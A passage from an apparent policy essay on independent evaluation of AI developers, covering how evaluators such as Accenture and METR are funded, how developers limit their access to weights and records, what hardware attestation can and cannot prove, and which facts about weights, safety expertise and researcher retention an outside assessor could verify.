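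Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better in the long run. Stanciuc (2026) highlights this contradiction in her headline, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The partnership is not exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name more evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds.

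### Who should pay?

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. These fees gave Andersen good reason to keep Enron happy, and Andersen sometimes audited work it had helped to design. In other professions, auditors consider their independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees.

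By that measure, Accenture looks safe. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, compared with annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the fees could be a far larger share of revenue at Faculty, whose managers will run the evaluation.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that almost anyone qualified to judge a developer has worked for one, has taken money from an investor in one, or has friends at one. Having assessors disclose their ties and wait between jobs seems more realistic than looking for assessors with no ties.

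Insurers could pay for the assessments instead, and they would want accurate ones. But they would care mainly about losses they cover, and Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Funding assessments through a levy on all developers, with an outside body choosing the assessors, would make assessors more independent of the companies they examine than insurer funding would. Brundage and colleagues list both ideas but recommend neither, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

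Changing who pays evaluators would not be enough to make them independent while developers control access. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, so it has a reason to soften its report. It would be more independent if the developer could not end the engagement early or choose a replacement alone.

### Do secrets justify the limits?

Developers have a serious reason to limit assessors' access. Anyone with access to the weights could steal them or be blackmailed, and assessors also learn about training methods that rivals would like to copy. Accenture plans to work for other developers, and Reuters reported in October that companies feared evaluators might carry secrets to competitors.

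The argument is strongest for the weights. If 40 people can copy a model, giving Apollo's six the same access would increase that number by 15%. But assessors rarely need to be able to copy a model. They can send it questions through a controlled connection, and they can check the list of who has access without having access themselves. During METR and Redwood's trial, OpenAI accompanied the researchers and gave them devices that never left the premises. Precautions like these protect secrets while still letting assessors see them.

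Slack is a harder case because employees' messages can contain trade secrets, as the 2023 break-in at OpenAI showed. A reasonable compromise would let assessors use the company's own devices to search the channels where staff discuss safety and security. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for the rule about unapproved employees, because an assessor already bound by a confidentiality agreement could hear a worried engineer in private and keep trade secrets out of the report.

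Some disputes will remain, since a company can describe almost any embarrassing record as a security risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest quick, independent mediation. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do, which would at least discourage secrecy. They propose that the board receive the full report even when the public gets a redacted one. The full report would help a safety committee more than a published summary would. It is unclear whether OpenAI's committee will receive its assessors' reports in full.

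### What a chip can prove

Technology such as hardware attestation, one of the tools of an AAL-4 audit, could ease the conflict between secrecy and access. A suitable chip holds a secret key that only the chip can use. When the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, and the chip signs that fingerprint with its key. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. An assessor compares it with the fingerprint of the software the company promised to run. If they match and the signature is genuine, she has good evidence of which software the machine loaded.

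An outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the hardware. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering. A program with a dangerous flaw would also pass, because matching fingerprints don't measure the software's quality.

Attestation also can't show that no second copy of the weights exists. Even if all 10,000 of a company's chips report that they are running approved software, a thief can still run the model on an unmonitored chip in another country. Attestation is more useful for preventing theft. A company can encrypt its weights and release the key only to machines that prove they are running approved software, so a stolen file is useless without the key. But that doesn't protect weights that somebody copied before they were encrypted or from a machine that had already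 unlocked them.

Similar hardware could let assessors test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

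### What an outsider could learn about each asset

The table assumes an assessor with months of access, a free choice of whom to interview, and honest records.

| Asset | Can confirm | Can infer | Cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Who has permission to copy them; where the listed copies are; whether a control stopped a particular test | How difficult a theft would be for a given kind of attacker | Whether an undiscovered copy exists |
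| Safety know-how | Which tests the company ran; whether today's team can repeat them and spot planted faults | Whether the company could cope if certain experts left | Whether the team would recognize a kind of danger that no one has thought to test |
| Researchers | Who joined, left or moved to other work | Why people leave, and whether those who stay feel free to object | What people are too afraid to tell any interviewer |

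Someone relying on public information could confirm only what the company has promised, what its assessors have published, and which well-known researchers have left.

Retention of safety researchers would be the easiest of these facts to verify. An assessor could compare January's list of safety researchers with December's payroll and ask each team what those who remain now work on. She could do most of this in a few days without seeing any code or weights, so the usual objection that outside checks would expose secrets hardly applies. To protect the privacy of people on small teams, she could publish only totals. OpenAI has not announced such a check, and Anthropic has not said whether Accenture will make one.
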